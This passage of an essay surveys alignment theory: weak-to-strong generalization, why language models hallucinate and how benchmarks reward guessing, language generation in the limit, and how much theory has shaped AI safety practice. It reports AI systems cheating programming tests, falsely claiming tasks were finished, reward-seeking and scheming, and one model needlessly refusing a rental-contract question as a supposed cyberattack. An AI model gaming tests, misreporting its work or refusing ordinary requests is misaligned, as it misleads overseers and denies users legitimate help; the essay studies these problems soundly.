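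*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) shows that, for tasks where the answer is a number, the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the disagreement between the two. All three are measured as average squared differences. Suppose the truth is the point (0, 0) and the teacher's answer is (3, 4), but the student can only give answers of the form (x, 0). The closest it can get to its teacher is (3, 0). The teacher's squared error is 3² + 4² = 25, the disagreement is 4² = 16, and the student's squared error is 3² = 9.

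The student has copied only the mistake it could represent. In general, the theorem requires that the student be able to represent the truth, and that the average of any two rules it can represent also be a rule it can represent. When these conditions hold, a developer could estimate the improvement without any correct labels by measuring how much the two models disagree. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to sorting inputs into categories. It also relaxes the condition about averages, but this adds an error term.

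This explanation isn't very reassuring about human teachers. A student that can reproduce all its teacher's mistakes, and that trains until it matches the teacher perfectly, does no better than the teacher. A capable model can probably reproduce people's systematic mistakes easily, such as preferring answers that flatter them.

Later theorems give reasons why a student might not copy everything from its teacher, such as that developers may stop training early or penalise complicated rules. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows that a student can outperform its teacher without either of these, and with no more capacity than the teacher, because a limited number of labelled examples doesn't contain enough information to reproduce the teacher exactly. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the student still needs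 a fairly good teacher, and that too much training makes it copy the teacher's errors.

Theorists have worked out how much a student can improve on its teacher in networks where the first layer is random and training sets only the last. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that if the teacher's errors come mostly from random variation in its training sample, a student can always improve faster with more data than the teacher does. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that for one family of target functions, the student's error shrinks like the square of the teacher's, so a tenfold drop in the teacher's error means a hundredfold drop in the student's. No student in this setting can do better, and for other targets or stopping times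 there may be no gain. Language models train all their layers, so these results suggest what to look for in them but don't predict how much a particular model will gain.

Anthropic has since used AI agents to work on the practical problem. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods on small models that judged which of two chatbot replies was better. Their best result recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents working in parallel recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. The agents could check their progress without limit against a score based on the correct labels, which nobody would have when supervising a superhuman AI. They also found shortcuts that needed no teacher, such as noticing that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often right.

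When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a percentage point, which could have been due to chance. They suspect they didn't draw out enough of the larger model's knowledge. They also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features specific to the data and models used to develop them.

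## Why language models state falsehoods, and what theory says can be done

A student model can learn falsehoods from a bad teacher, but language models also produce them when their training text contains none. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. In 2023, a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting research that cited cases a language model had invented.

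### What it means for a model to be calibrated

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, extend this idea to models that generate text. A model is calibrated if, for each probability, the statements it generates with that probability together make up the same share of its output as of the text it learned from.

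The definition applies to statements because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Older models that chose each word based only on the previous two were calibrated word by word, but they mostly produced gibberish.

Calibration doesn't require much skill, since a forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day is calibrated. But a model that predicts text as well as possible will be calibrated, and developers train models to predict text during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

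### Facts that appear only once

Suppose the training text contains a million statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. Then the chance that the next birthday statement is about someone new is about 20%. We can estimate this by taking one of the million statements out at random and checking whether the same person's birthday appears in the rest. It will be missing if it appeared only once, which happens 20% of the time. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

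A model that only repeated birthdays from its training text would make no mistakes, but it wouldn't be calibrated, because those birthdays make up only about 80% of real birthday statements. About 20% of a calibrated model's birthday statements must therefore be ones it hasn't seen. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out which of these are true, and with 364 wrong dates for every right one, nearly all of them will be false.

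Kalai and Vempala's theorem makes this argument precise. With probability at least 99%, for a model trained on n documents,

hallucination rate ≥ (share of facts seen once) − (miscalibration) − 300 × (number of facts)/(number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The theorem assumes that the training text is entirely true, that each document contains at most one fact, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It holds for any kind of model and any training method.

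The theorem is useless for birthdays because its third term, 300/364, is 0.82, far more than the 20% it is subtracted from. The theorem suits facts with vastly more false alternatives, such as who ate what, where and when. Kalai and Vempala also proved a version without their assumption about how probability is spread over unseen facts, but *Innovation* (2026) points out that this version gives no guarantee once the number of documents exceeds roughly the number of unseen statements per fact. For birthdays, that would be a few hundred documents.

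Kalai and colleagues fixed the birthday case in 2025 by treating each person as a separate question with one right answer. Their lower bound on the error rate is the share of training examples that are birthdays appearing once, minus only 2/364 for the number of possible dates and a term that shrinks as the training set grows. If 20% of 100 million training examples are birthdays that appear once, a calibrated model must be wrong at least 18% of the time.

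No general theorem could give a much higher figure. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple program that repeats known facts 80% of the time and picks an unseen statement at random the other 20% of the time. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and at most 20% of its statements are false.

The theorem doesn't explain the most notorious hallucinations, such as invented references. Books and articles usually appear many times in a large collection of text, in catalogues, CVs and bibliographies, so a model can be calibrated without inventing references. It can also be calibrated without getting arithmetic wrong, since arithmetic follows rules. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may invent references because they have limited capacity to store so many facts.

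### From judging statements to generating them

The 2025 paper covers other kinds of error by comparing two tasks, generating true statements and recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text and half are falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model's probability of generating it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

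err ≥ 2 × err_test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_test is the share of the test it gets wrong, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration at that one threshold.

The proof is short. Suppose the model wrongly accepts a tenth of all falsehoods. It generates each of these with probability above 1/|E|, so they make up more than a tenth of its output. Suppose it also wrongly rejects true statements that make up a tenth of the training text. If the model is calibrated, about a tenth of its output must then consist of statements it generates with probability at most 1/|E|. Very little of that output can be true, because there are only |V| true statements, so those it rejects make up at most |V|/|E| of its output. The model therefore gets a tenth of the test wrong, but at least about a fifth of its output is false, which explains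 the factor of 2.

If a person's birthday never appeared in training, the model can do no better than chance on the test, so err_test is 1/2. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A model that guesses dates at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is almost the same rate.

The comparison is useful because learning theorists have studied for decades why classifiers make mistakes. One reason is that no pattern exists, as with people's birthdays. Another is that the model can't represent the pattern. A model that sees only the previous two words can't tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "his mind" or "her mind", so it gets at least half of such sentences wrong. DeepSeek-V3 said in ten trials that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, probably in part because it receives the word in chunks such as "EEP". DeepSeek-R1, which spells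 the word out before answering, counts the single D correctly. Better reasoning can fix this kind of error, but it can't supply a birthday missing from the data.

The inequality also shows how to avoid hallucinations. A program with a list of questions and correct answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never state a falsehood. It would be badly calibrated as a model of human writing, but that would not matter to its users. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after post-training, when developers adjust a model's behaviour. Kalai and Vempala take this as a sign that post-training gives up some calibration in return for fewer hallucinations. Despite their paper's title, they say their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable.

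### Why grading rewards guessing

Developers have good reason to remove hallucinations in post-training, yet many remain. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests on which companies compete. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, guessing never lowers a model's expected score, however uncertain the model is. A guess at someone's birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none.

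They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still score "I don't know" below an answer that contains some falsehoods. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight of the same benchmarks and adds that reward models have a similar effect if they favour confident, detailed answers.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. For a threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which is a slip.) A model that is right with probability p then expects

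p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from answering, which is above zero only if p is more than 0.75.

Suppose a model is certain of 60 answers out of 100 and has a 50% chance of being right on each of the other 40. If it answers everything, it gets about 80 right and 20 wrong. Under ordinary grading it scores about 80 points, compared with 60 if it says "I don't know" to the 40 uncertain questions. With a threshold of 0.75, each wrong answer loses 3 points, so the model scores about 20 if it guesses and still scores 60 if it says "I don't know".

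Exams such as India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT have used penalties like this. Kalai and colleagues want every question to state the threshold because the right penalty depends on the use. A wrong answer about a drug dose matters more than one about a film. Stating the threshold also lets a single model adjust and do best under every penalty. Otherwise, a model that often declines to answer would do best under some penalties, and one that guesses more would do best under others. They also want to change the established benchmarks rather than only add another hallucination test, which would have little influence while hundreds of existing tests reward guessing.

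OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper, illustrates the problem with SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, the newer model would score −4 per 100 questions and the older one −51. Both would have scored higher by never answering, which would give them 0.

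Benchmarks do create this incentive, but these papers don't measure how much of the problem it causes. Benchmarks affect models only indirectly, by influencing which models and training methods companies choose, and a company could decide that its customers care more about avoiding false statements than about slightly higher benchmark scores.

### Generating a language without identifying it

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study what is possible without the probabilities that Kalai and Vempala rely on. An adversary secretly picks a language, which here means an infinite set of valid strings, from a known list of candidates. The adversary then reveals the language's strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each one, the algorithm outputs a string and gets no feedback on whether it was right. The algorithm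 succeeds if, from some point on, every string it outputs is valid and not yet revealed.

Mark Gold proved in 1967 that an algorithm often can't work out which language the adversary picked. Suppose the candidates are the set of all integers and, for each integer a, the set of integers from a upwards. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the algorithm guesses "from 0 upwards", which it must eventually do because that could be the right answer. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the guess changes to "from −1 upwards", then reveals −2, and so on forever. The adversary eventually reveals every integer, so the language is all the integers, but the algorithm never settles on it.

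Generating is easy in this example. The algorithm can always name an integer larger than any it has seen, which is valid whichever candidate is right. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some algorithm succeeds for every list of candidates, even an infinite one. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarises their algorithm. The algorithm keeps a chain of candidates that fit all the strings so far, each contained in the one before, and picks a new string from the smallest one it has considered. Eventually the true language joins the chain. Every later candidate in the chain is contained in it, so from then on the algorithm's strings are valid.

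The drawback is that the algorithm may generate only a small part of the language. In the example, it never outputs −1,000, which is valid if the language is all the integers and invalid if the language starts at −5. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, in which a trained model produces only a narrow range of outputs, and ask whether the trade-off is unavoidable. Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas showed in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid strings or miss some valid ones. Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju studied the same question in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024).

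The trade-off is less severe if a few errors are acceptable. In the integer example, an algorithm could spend one step in a hundred working through a list of all the integers and choose safe outputs on the rest. It would eventually cover any of the candidate languages, and in the long run at least 99% of its strings would be valid. Two papers study such generators. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) allows errors to continue forever and measures precision (how much of the output is valid) and recall (how much of the language the output covers). *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) counts errors per step. It requires the adversary to reveal a new string each time, because an adversary could otherwise repeat old ones, delaying useful examples and raising the error rate.

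A safety requirement makes the problem much harder. For example, always naming a larger integer no longer works if some large integers are harmful and the algorithm has to find out which. In *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) prove that generating safely is at least as hard as identifying a language in Gold's sense, which is impossible for most interesting lists of candidate languages. They also find some cases in which safe generation is feasible.

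All these results concern what happens eventually, which may be too late to matter. Even for some very simple kinds of language, an algorithm needs an infeasibly large number of examples. Real text also has statistical regularities that an adversary's list may lack, and developers can tell a model when it is wrong.

### Retrieval and other objections

Many chatbots now look things up before they answer, which changes the setting of the calibration theorem. Kalai and Vempala recommend consulting a database of facts, even one built only from the training text. They also see no statistical reason for a model to misstate a document it has been given, because it can check its answer against the text.

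But searching doesn't help a model count letters, and when a search finds nothing useful, ordinary grading still rewards a guess. *CalibraRL* (2026), which trains retrieval-using models to hallucinate less, therefore counts refusals separately from errors. Its measures include the share of answered questions that the model gets right and the share of all questions that it either gets right or declines. On the SimpleQA figures, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score 46% and 74%, and o4-mini 24% and 25%. Neither measure is enough alone; a model that never answers, for example, gets 100% on the second.

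A more serious limitation is that facts seen once are a narrow model of knowledge. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real facts overlap. A statement that Alex Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday implies that Wilkins has been to Salumeria, even if no document says so. Many facts are also partly predictable, and a document with several facts might help a model avoid errors, so the true minimum could be lower than the theorem's. The argument about grading doesn't depend on these points because it assumes only that the model is sometimes unsure.

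### What current models do

In November 2025, Declan Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark that penalises wrong answers and lets models decline to answer. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a wrong answer loses one point, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero at launch.

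Scores have since risen a lot. The table gives results for three models at their highest settings, from successive versions of the leaderboard. The two middle columns are calculated from each model's accuracy and net score. The last column is the hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right.

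| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

The October 2026 revision of the questions can't explain the rise, because it removed those that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores. Much of the improvement comes from models' greater knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads with a net score of 67, still gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right.

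Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have hallucination rates of only 4%. Since their net scores are below Claude Fable 5.2's, they can't have answered much more than two-thirds of the questions correctly. Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With a penalty of three points per error, Claude Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 36 = 43, while a model that got 60% right and had a 4% hallucination rate would score about 55. The comparison is a little unfair to Claude, which might have declined to answer more often if told of the higher penalty.

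The next-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. This fits OpenAI's point that a model can recognise the limits of its knowledge without knowing much. It also shows why a low hallucination rate is a poor target by itself.

Some benchmarks of professional work have become stricter too. The current version of a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with Harvey, a legal AI company, gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. There is less sign of change in the established benchmarks, where Kalai and colleagues most wanted it. A year after their paper, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) still cited it for the point that mainstream benchmarks penalise models for declining to answer.

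## Whether the theory has changed how AI systems are made safe

Some new benchmarks use the grading rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, but few established ones do. Most of the theory has had even less effect on practice, as theorists themselves readily acknowledge. In October 2025 Aaronson repeated his 2024 judgement that progress in alignment had been almost entirely empirical, though he called some of it amazing. Researchers had learned to train models from human feedback, to provoke them into scheming (pursuing a hidden goal) and to look inside them, but mostly by trial and error.

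Resolution's founders wrote in 2026 that no non-profit working on alignment theory had yet affected deep learning at the scale of the largest models. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the big AI companies do hardly any theory. He said they used to be a bit dismissive of it and now say they want to do it, but still don't.

Irving and his co-founders have an incentive to say this, since they raise money for theory by arguing that companies neglect it. Their claims are also narrower than they sound. The founders' claim is about non-profits and how deep learning works, so it doesn't cover the watermark Aaronson devised at OpenAI, which only changes how a trained model picks tokens. Irving's claim is about how much theory companies do, and a company that does none can still use a theorem from a university.

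### Why companies rely on experiments

Irving's explanation is that experiments have worked. Machine learning has advanced for decades by trial and error, which has also made products reasonably safe so far. He thinks the companies might be right to continue this way, but he disagrees with them about whether evidence from today's models will still apply to models much more capable than people.

Irving and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, argued at a blackboard at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019 about whether a model trained on good behaviour would go on behaving well as it grew. Amodei expected that it would. Irving expects something to change when models pass human level, and all the data comes from before that point. He gives an example of good behaviour failing to carry over to a new task, from Sparrow, a chatbot project at DeepMind in about 2022. After the team trained a model to answer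 factual questions without saying racist things, they trained it to write poetry, and it readily wrote horrible racist poems.

The interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that a much more capable model would surely see the connection. Irving replied that Claude Fable had recently treated a question about his rental contract as a possible cyberattack and refused to help. This shows that newer models still misjudge ordinary requests, but refusing needlessly is a much less worrying mistake than writing a racist poem. Irving accepts that generalisation may improve as models do, but he doesn't want to rely on it as heavily as the companies do.

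Some machine-learning researchers instead suspect that theory suits cryptography better than deep learning. They point out that people who work in computer security usually make attacks harder one improvement at a time, rather than look for airtight guarantees. A proof about an encryption algorithm, for example, doesn't stop an employee from leaking the key.

This is a good argument against expecting a proof that a whole AI system is safe, but a weaker one against proving things about its parts. Cryptographers developed modern encryption and digital signatures by aiming for guarantees, and security engineers rely on both while patching the rest of their systems.

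The harder problem, which Aaronson put at 90% of the total, is to define good behaviour mathematically. Irving doesn't expect anyone to specify a superintelligence's goals exactly before it is too late, and he told 80,000 Hours that "we're not going to make it" if the target has to be precise. He hopes that it won't have to be, because a model that is close enough to good might help train its successors in ways that correct small errors.

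### What developers and evaluators do differently

A fair way to judge the theory's influence is by whether anyone who builds, tests or regulates AI does something they wouldn't have done without a definition or theorem. The clearest example is watermarking. Google and Anthropic now mark text with schemes related to Aaronson's, although these don't make the models behave better.

The effect on testing is less certain. AA-Omniscience penalises wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues recommended, but exams did this long before, and the benchmark's developers could have had the idea without the theory. ARC's work on rare failures would change testing more if it succeeded, but so far its methods have beaten sampling only on untrained networks.

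Impossibility theorems can show that some plans are not worth trying, such as those that depend on a text watermark that survives every attacker, a checker that works for every program, or an inspection of the weights that always reveals a backdoor. But it is hard to find a company that dropped a plan because of one of these theorems. Their effect has mostly been to change what other theorists work on.

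Debate is the best example of a plan that changed, because obfuscated arguments led Irving and others to design new protocols. But Irving says the problem was "found first in empirics", and that it was then easy to write down a theoretical model of it.

Theorists have also supplied some of the vocabulary of AI safety. According to Irving, the leading companies' plans for superintelligence all combine training a model's character, monitoring it closely and some version of scalable oversight, with models helping to supervise themselves. Complexity theorists made scalable oversight a question about a weak verifier and a strong prover, which at least makes it possible to say when a method fails. But Irving says nobody can yet prove that the oversight methods now in use would succeed, even in a simplified mathematical model of a superintelligent AI.

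The theory's largest effect may be through the people who work on it. Barak works at OpenAI, and Christiano sits on the committee that oversees safety there. Aaronson, Christiano, Irving and Tsimerman advise the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal whose senior editors include Murfet. It pays reviewers, with a bonus for finishing early, publishes a summary of the reviews with each paper, and accepts preprints in any format. The journal could help young theorists who want to work on safety but still need refereed publications.

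Much of the remaining theory has had no visible effect on deployed systems. This includes work on learners that refuse unfamiliar inputs, imitators that ask a person for help, and ways to clean a backdoored model without finding the backdoor, as well as theorems about generating a language in the limit. Most of these results depend on assumptions that nobody has shown to hold for language models.

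### Human feedback as a test case

If training from human feedback counted as a success of theory, it would be by far the biggest, because companies use it to train most chatbots. Christiano, a learning theorist, led the research behind it. Resolution's founders credit Irving with an important early role in establishing it at OpenAI and DeepMind. The comparison with NP, whose solutions are easy to check, also gives a reason to expect the method to work.

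But nobody derived the method from a theorem. Irving recalls that Christiano and Alec Radford, who worked on OpenAI's early language models, tried it on language in the summer of 2017 and it didn't work. It worked later, with better language models. No theorem had predicted either result, and Irving, Christiano and Amodei didn't publish their comparison with P and NP until 2018. Engineers with no interest in complexity theory could easily have thought of rewarding the answers that people prefer.

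The theory did help explain why human feedback would fail once people couldn't tell good work from bad, and the three authors proposed debate for that case years before chatbots were capable enough for it to be necessary. Human feedback is therefore better evidence for the value of hiring theorists than for the value of theorems. Even the case for hiring theorists is qualified by Irving's background, since his doctorate was in computational physics and he had worked on simulations at Pixar.

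### Predicting what training will reward

Recent work on reinforcement learning challenges Irving's claim about the companies more directly. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that earn high rewards. Developers want to know in advance whether training will also strengthen a bad habit, such as cheating on programming tests.

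The developers behind *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrowed an equation from population genetics to predict this. Their training method compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group and divides the difference by the standard deviation, which gives the attempt's "advantage". Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction π of attempts, and its average advantage is Ā. Then

d(ln π)/dt = κη × Ā

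where t counts batches of training and κη is a constant that the developers estimated from a single run. A behaviour with a positive advantage spreads roughly exponentially at first, like a useful gene.

For example, suppose honest attempts pass a test half the time, cheating always passes, and 1% of attempts cheat. A pass earns 1 and a failure 0, so the average reward is 0.505 and the standard deviation is about 0.5. Cheating has an advantage of (1 − 0.505)/0.5, or 0.99. If κη is 0.01, cheating doubles about every 70 batches at first and makes up half of all attempts after about 450. Making cheating 100 times rarer beforehand, at one attempt in 10,000, only doubles the time it takes to reach half, to about 910 batches.

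Changing the reward works better. If the grader detects the cheating and gives it a reward of 0, its advantage becomes about −0.99, and the rate of cheating halves every 70 batches instead.

The equation also predicts how fast the average reward, R, will rise. Each kind of attempt grows in proportion to its advantage, (r − R)/σ, where r is its reward and σ is the standard deviation of rewards in the group. The average of r × (r − R) is σ², so dividing by σ gives

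dR/dt = κη × σ

With pass-or-fail rewards, the standard deviation σ is 0.5 when half the attempts pass and about 0.1 when 99% pass, so progress is about a fifth as fast in the second case. If every attempt fails, σ is zero and the model learns nothing.

The developers found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning helped predict its frequency afterwards, but training could change it greatly. Adding the advantage to the calculation made the predictions more accurate. They compared predicted and actual gains in reward across 318 training runs, and reported that the equation accurately predicted how changes to the reward would suppress misbehaviour.

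A toy model called *Physics of RL* had applied similar reasoning to reward-seeking, in which a model works out what earns reward and then does it. A trick that works on one kind of task earns reward only there, but reasoning about the reward can help on every task, so more varied training should favour reward-seeking. In the toy model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start. This is only a hypothesis about real models, but it matters because companies train on varied tasks to make their models more useful.

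Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, says that discussion of this question has relied mostly on qualitative arguments, and that measurements would let people test them. The researchers checked the framework against several training set-ups.

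Of the paper's seven authors, four work at Apollo and one each at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a safety non-profit. According to a note, the research agenda and broader judgements are those of the Apollo authors. So two people at the companies helped with an outside organisation's theory, which does little to refute Irving. Earlier work is better evidence against him. Kalai worked on the theory of hallucination while at OpenAI, and Lattimore proved limits on watermark detection while at Google DeepMind. Irving's "hardly any" may still be fair relative to the number of experiments the companies run.

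Unlike most of the theory that complexity theorists and cryptographers have brought to AI safety, these equations predict what usually happens and give no guarantee about the worst case. That may make them easier for companies to adopt, because companies can compare the predictions with training runs they already do.

These ideas, or similar ones, have already influenced one evaluator's plans. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research made testing for scheming its second priority, behind studying whether and how training will produce it. Apollo wrote that tests remain useful for suggesting hypotheses but "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

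### Whether AI will speed up theory more than experiments

Resolution and RESI both plan to use AI heavily in their research. Irving argues that AI may automate theory sooner than experiments because a computer can check a proof. Developers can reward a model for every correct proof without asking a person to judge it, and models are best at tasks with clear rewards. A proof also helps researchers decide which of an AI's many ideas deserve attention. Resolution's founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", though they add that experiments can always add confidence to a proof about a simplified model.

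AI models produced important mathematics in 2026. Resolution's founders cite the disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Claude also found a quantum algorithm for structured lattices, which is itself a result in theoretical computer science. A model that can prove new guarantees can also break the assumptions behind old ones, so this ability has both benefits and risks for safety.

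Someone still has to choose what to prove. Resolution's founders concede that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models don't yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. Two mistakes in earlier work show that a proof checker can catch an invalid proof but not a badly chosen statement. The first version of prover-estimator debate had a false main theorem, so a proof checker would have rejected its proof. Dunbar and Aaronson's paper on the no-coincidence conjecture gave the network too few input bits, which made the printed conjecture false. A proof checker would have accepted a correct disproof of it, but that disproof would not have shown whether networks have explanations.

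Irving thinks some good definitions may be easy to find, because alignment is at most about 25 years old and few people have worked on its theory. RESI's founders expect definitions and methods to develop together, as they did in cryptography, where a new protocol could lead researchers to the right concept. But definitions can take a long time. People used ciphers for centuries before Shannon defined perfect secrecy, although few of them were looking for a definition.

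In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) raise a broader objection. Irving is a co-author, so he evidently doesn't consider his own argument conclusive. The paper distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, on which experts can reasonably disagree. Alignment researchers constantly have to decide what a result implies about a real model, which is a fuzzy task. They can't release a dangerous model to see whether it misbehaves, so they have to rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.

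Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about mistakes rather than sabotage. Even an AI with no hidden goals could write a convincing but wrong report that its successor is safe. Training it on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Some errors may also be unlike human ones. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. The paper gives figures for two models from earlier in 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples.

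Correct results can also mislead if researchers combine them badly. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten clear it is one in ten billion. But if all ten use the same test for scheming, and there is a 5% chance that the test doesn't work at all, the chance that all ten clear the model is at least 5%. AI systems used as researchers will probably share blind spots too if they have the same weights and training data. Machine-checked proofs don't avoid this problem, since a hundred theorems based on the same bad definition would all mislead.

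Scalable oversight could help people judge fuzzy work, but Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods, including debate, have no good way to combine correlated evidence. The plan to automate theory is therefore partly circular, because people would need better oversight before they could trust the AIs that are supposed to develop that oversight.

*Can we safely automate alignment research* is more optimistic about experiments, arguing that much of alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. If so, theory's advantage from checkable proofs may be smaller than Irving suggests. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that science often takes a long time to get things right. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. Michelson and Morley's experiment cast doubt on this in 1887. Einstein's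 special relativity followed 18 years later, in 1905, and researchers may not have that long to correct a mistake about a superintelligence.

Anthropic's trial with nine Claude agents suggests that having a clear score matters more to how easily research can be automated than whether the work is theoretical. The agents' experiments scored very well on small models but gained almost nothing on a production model. A theorem about a simplified model could fail to carry over in the same way.

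### Partial confidence or safety by design

Resolution's founders would like a proof that a superintelligence is safe before anyone builds it, but they expect to settle for much less. They know of no single approach that is likely to succeed, so they are pursuing several, including complexity theory, learning theory and the study of models' personalities. One of their aims is to prove that, with enough training and data, a training method such as debate leads to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour. These proofs will make simplifying assumptions about training. The founders want to bring real training as close as they can to what the theorems describe, but they don't intend to prove the same result for neural networks.

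They hope that partial results will fill one another's gaps. For example, a theorem might show that two debaters do best by being honest, but this is useless if training never leads them to that strategy. Learning theorists might show which strategies training can reach. Irving would also count it as progress to show a company, even if only in a toy setting, that one algorithm fails because of a particular obstacle that another avoids. The company could then try the better algorithm at full scale.

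RESI's founders want to specify a safety property first, then design a system that has it, with guarantees that people can analyse before release. They value testing but say it can't rule out an important class of failures. They compare current practice to early aviation, when engineers flew a plane, fixed what went wrong and flew it again, until they understood turbulence and other phenomena well enough to design for them. They also want to know whether guarantees still hold when models, tools, people and institutions work together.

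RESI's approach would achieve more if it worked, because a guarantee can cover attacks nobody has thought of. But it seems less likely to work soon, since it needs exact definitions of safety and systems built to meet them, whereas today's models are trained on examples. RESI's founders say they don't depend on a single breakthrough, because definitions and impossibility results could improve existing systems in the meantime.

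Resolution can use weaker results, but it will have to judge how much to trust a theorem whose assumptions are only roughly true. No theorem can settle that, and Bowkis and colleagues warn about this kind of fuzzy judgement.

Both organisations need companies to adopt their methods. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives them some encouragement in *Import AI 461*. He thinks companies can more or less manage today's failures by monitoring models and fixing problems, but that they need better alignment techniques before AI systems start building their successors. He also values Resolution's independence from the companies.

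RESI's founders expect companies to have a commercial reason to adopt safer designs, since safety concerns already delay some releases. Irving is less confident. He told 80,000 Hours that the methods that work may be slower and more expensive than those that don't, perhaps by a factor of two to ten, and that competing companies would find it hard to use them. He thinks even a little coordination by governments could be enough to change that. Aaronson's watermark didn't make ChatGPT's answers worse, but OpenAI still didn't deploy its version until the law changed.
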